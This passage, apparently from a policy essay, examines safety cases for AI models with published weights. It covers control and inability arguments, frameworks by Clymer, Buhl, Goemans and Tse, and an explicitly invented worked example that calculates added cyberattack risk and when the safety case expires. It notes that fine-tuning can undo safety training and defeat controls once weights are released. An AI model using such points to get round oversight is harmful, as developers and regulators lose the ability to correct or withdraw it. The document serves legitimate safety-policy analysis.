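Control arguments require secure weights, so they can't be used once the weights are published. A trustworthiness argument describes the model as the developer trained it, but others can retrain it. An AI adviser would have to vouch for every version others might make, and Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that no AI system was close to credible enough for that role.

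That leaves inability, the only one of these arguments framed for a model without restrictions. Testers imagine that the developer has published the weights and look for ways people could use them to cause a catastrophe. They then design safer stand-in tasks, fine-tune the model to perform them, and show that it still fails.

Even this argument can depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The model has to remain incapable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, although people will keep finding better scaffolds. The developer can watch for such progress and withdraw the model if necessary, which requires secure weights, or it can show that the model is far below the dangerous level. After a release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so the argument has to rely on that margin of safety.

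Clymer and colleagues think that inability arguments can be very strong but will not work for much more powerful systems. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also expect developers to move on to other arguments. Developers of hosted models may be able to do so, but developers who publish weights have no other arguments to use.

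*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the developer might test whether the model lets a technically minded non-expert find security flaws as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

Because nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, the developer has to show that it monitors for them, will revise the safety case if they appear, and can quickly take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, and say its safety case may therefore need more foresight. They do not say what could replace the emergency shutdown.

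### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. In aviation, they say, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Safety cases for AI mostly start with a finished model and look for dangerous behaviour. A proper case would begin with the design and continue until the system is decommissioned.

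They also criticise the structure of the argument by Goemans and colleagues, which rests the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. This is also the claim that depends on being able to take the model offline, so much of the evidence would be missing for a release.

The objection is particularly important for released weights, because the developer can't change them after release. It is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do want developers to start the safety case during development and keep it up to date. Repository operators already work in stages. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* (2009), which draws on answers from 19 organisations in 11 countries, they typically use a safety case to support the decision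 to move to the next stage. An AI developer could write the first version of its safety case before choosing the training data, while it can still filter that data.

The later part of this lifelong approach also assumes continued control of the model. Feakins and colleagues' example includes controls after deployment, and nobody can decommission a released model. They also briefly sketch how to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. They think developers cannot completely remove such knowledge from the training data, so they add training with human feedback, and then training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. People who modify a released model can often undo both kinds of training.

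### A framework written for open weights

Tse and colleagues start from the developer's loss of control over a model once its weights are public. They adapted an earlier risk framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and list the measures in it that stop working after such a release: identity checks, filters on requests and answers, oversight of deployment, and rollback.

Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, which develops open models and has an interest in a standard that allows it to publish them. Their account of lost controls is still credible because it is inconvenient for Z.ai.

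They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model and who can oversee it. After a release, this could be almost anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. Among people, they distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them.
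- **Societal resilience:** how much harm a society can withstand and recover from.

A release crosses the threshold when environment, threat and capability together exceed what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this. They ask instead for an overall judgement, which puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody modifies them maliciously. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage the release, for example by giving only vetted researchers access. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

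These zones resemble the three regions of risk that Buhl and colleagues describe in other industries: acceptable, unacceptable, and a middle region where operators must do everything reasonable to reduce the risk. The middle region suits a factory, whose operator can keep managing the risk. A developer that publishes weights without restrictions gives up most of that ability, so in practice such a release needs a green rating. A yellow rating is mainly a reason to choose another form of access, at least for now.

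Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower capability thresholds should be for open models than for hosted ones. The difference should depend on how the developer tests. If the developer tests the model only as released, the lower threshold has to allow for the capabilities that fine-tuning could add. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model as a malicious expert would, the test results include those capabilities, and lowering the threshold to allow for them would count them twice. The developer would still need a margin for future tools and the lack of monitoring.

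### A safety case for an imaginary release

None of these proposals contains a complete safety case for released weights, so the one below is invented, including all its figures. It covers only serious cyberattacks, such as one that shuts down a hospital's computers.

Suppose testers score a model's hacking ability from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 means a non-expert using the model performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Suppose also that a regulator lets all open releases together add at most 10 serious attacks a year to the number people could carry out with 2023 technology, and lets each release add at most one.

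The developer's top claim is that the model will add no more than one serious attack a year for two years after release, however people modify it. Five other claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | Method borrowed from repositories | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model stays below 60 even after hostile modification | An outside team fine-tunes it and tests it with the best tools available | Assume that a break-in has happened and calculate the consequences | The team came close to the best method |
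| Safeguards: nobody will publish a version without them for a stated time | Attacks that combine several methods, with their dates and costs | State what each barrier does and for how long | Nobody finds a much cheaper attack |
| Ceiling: the added attacks stay within the release's share | An estimate of how many people will misuse the model and how often they will succeed | A fixed dose limit for each source | The estimate is roughly right |
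| Validity: the other claims hold for two years | Past forecasts of progress, scored against what happened | State how far ahead predictions are meaningful | Progress does not speed up |
| Outside defences: other people will stop a stated share of attacks | Checks on repairs that companies have already made | Give only limited credit to controls that people must maintain | Defenders keep up their work |

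If the capability claim is true, the model adds little to this hazard, and the developer hardly needs the claims about safeguards and defences. If it is false, the safeguards and defences have to keep the harm below the ceiling.

### Running the case for a weak model

Let s be the model's score after hostile modification, m an allowance for what the testers missed, and g the number of points that better tools add each month. The capability claim holds for t months as long as

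s + m + g × t < 60

so it lasts for

(60 − s − m) / g months

Suppose a weak model scores 20 after modification, the allowance is 10 points, and tools add 1 point a month. The claim then lasts 30 months, which covers the two years with six months to spare. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many criminals will download the model or how long the safeguards will last.

The result is sensitive to how fast tools improve. If they add 2 points a month, the claim lasts only 15 months, so the two-year case fails. The developer could publish a case covering a shorter period or train a weaker model.

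A model that is weak at hacking may still be dangerous in other ways. For example, people can use such a model to make fake sexual images. The developer would therefore have to repeat the exercise for each hazard and, as Goemans and colleagues point out, also show that the combined risks are acceptable.

### Running it for a model near the frontier

Now suppose that a stronger model scores 55 after modification. Its measured score is still below 60, and a developer might be tempted to stop there. With the same allowance of 10 points, though, the formula gives

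(60 − 55 − 10) / 1 = −5 months

The capability claim therefore fails before the release. With these figures, a model must score below 26 to support a two-year claim.

Open models can come very close to closed ones in capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A developer can call such a model incapable only while frontier models are well below the dangerous level.

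Without the capability claim, the developer has to estimate the harm. Suppose that 400 groups a year try to misuse the stronger model, and that it raises each group's chance of carrying out a serious attack by 2 percentage points. If outside defences stop half of these attacks, the release adds

400 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 4 attacks a year

That is four times its share. Now suppose that the safeguards, while they hold, prevent 90% of the remaining attacks. The rate falls to 0.4 a year, and the release seems acceptable. But if somebody publishes an unrestricted version after three months, the total for the first year is

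0.4 × 3/12 + 4 × 9/12 = 3.1 attacks

The safeguards would have to hold for ten months to keep the first year's total down to one. The second year would then add four, so the two-year claim would still fail. A developer that hosted the same model might keep the rate near 0.4 by repairing the safeguards whenever somebody got past them.

Stronger outside defences could make the release acceptable, but they would have to stop 87.5% of the attacks instead of half, and the developer can't make them do so. The developer could also ask for an exception because an equally dangerous model is already available without safeguards. That might be reasonable, but it would replace the argument that the model is safe with one about marginal risk.

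The number of groups is the weakest figure in this calculation. With 50 groups, the release would add only half an attack a year, even with no safeguards. Nobody can count the groups, so a developer and its critics could reach opposite conclusions by assuming different numbers. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on risk because such limits would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. The weak model's case also uses numbers, but testers can measure the model's score, and forecasters can check the rate of progress. A regulator should trust a case based on a wide capability margin much more than one based on an estimate of the number of criminal groups.

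### When the safety case expires

The weak model's capability claim expires after 30 months. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case should state such limits, and give "valid for two years" as an example. Clymer and colleagues compare the end of a deployment window to the expiry of a certificate that regulators have to renew. They also want auditors to revoke the certificate early if new evidence undermines the case. If a hosted model's case expires, its developer has to renew it or switch the model off.

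Repository operators can also update their safety cases and act on what they learn while oversight lasts. But the final case, which supports closure, has to remain sound without further updates.

If a release has an expiry date, its safety case is good for only a limited time, like a hosted model's. But as with a sealed repository, nobody can be sure of acting when that time is up. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model moves into the red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, but they do not say what anyone would have to do when the case expires.

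A regulator could attach several duties to it:

- **Retest the weights.** The developer, or an outside team at its expense, could repeat the tests with current tools. If the weak model still scored well below 60, the developer could renew the case.
- **Warn defenders first.** If the model failed, publishing the result immediately could attract criminals. Software companies and hospitals should have some time to prepare.
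- **Stop offering the model.** Platforms and hosting companies could take it down, though this would mostly stop casual users.
- **Count the harm against later releases.** If an old model's expected harm rose from half an attack a year to two, all later releases together would have 1.5 fewer to add.
- **Delay the developer's next release.** The regulator could refuse to consider a new model until the developer had dealt with the old one.

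Delaying the next release is probably the strongest of these, because it concerns weights that the developer still controls. It would not work on a company that had gone bankrupt or stopped publishing models, but a deposit made before the release could at least pay for the retest. Developers would have a reason to choose long validity periods to postpone these duties, so an independent reviewer should set the rate of progress and the allowance for missed methods.

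These duties could all reduce harm, but an attack in the third year would be as much a consequence of the release as one in the first. A reviewer should therefore not approve a release only because its safety case is convincing for two years. The developer also needs an argument for the period after the safety case expires. Like the argument for closing a repository, it shouldn't depend on anyone acting.

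Such an argument might be possible for the weak model. With its score of 20 and the allowance of 10 points, it would stay below the dangerous level if better tools and further training could never add 30 points. Harness improvements stopped helping Gemma 4 12B, which suggests that such limits exist, but this evidence comes from one model and one set of methods. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2 unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think it is hard to rule out dangerous improvements after release even for a model that weak, and they ask for a large margin.

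A limit on future progress would not help in the case of the model near the frontier, because its score and the testers' allowance add up to 65 even with no further improvement in the tools.
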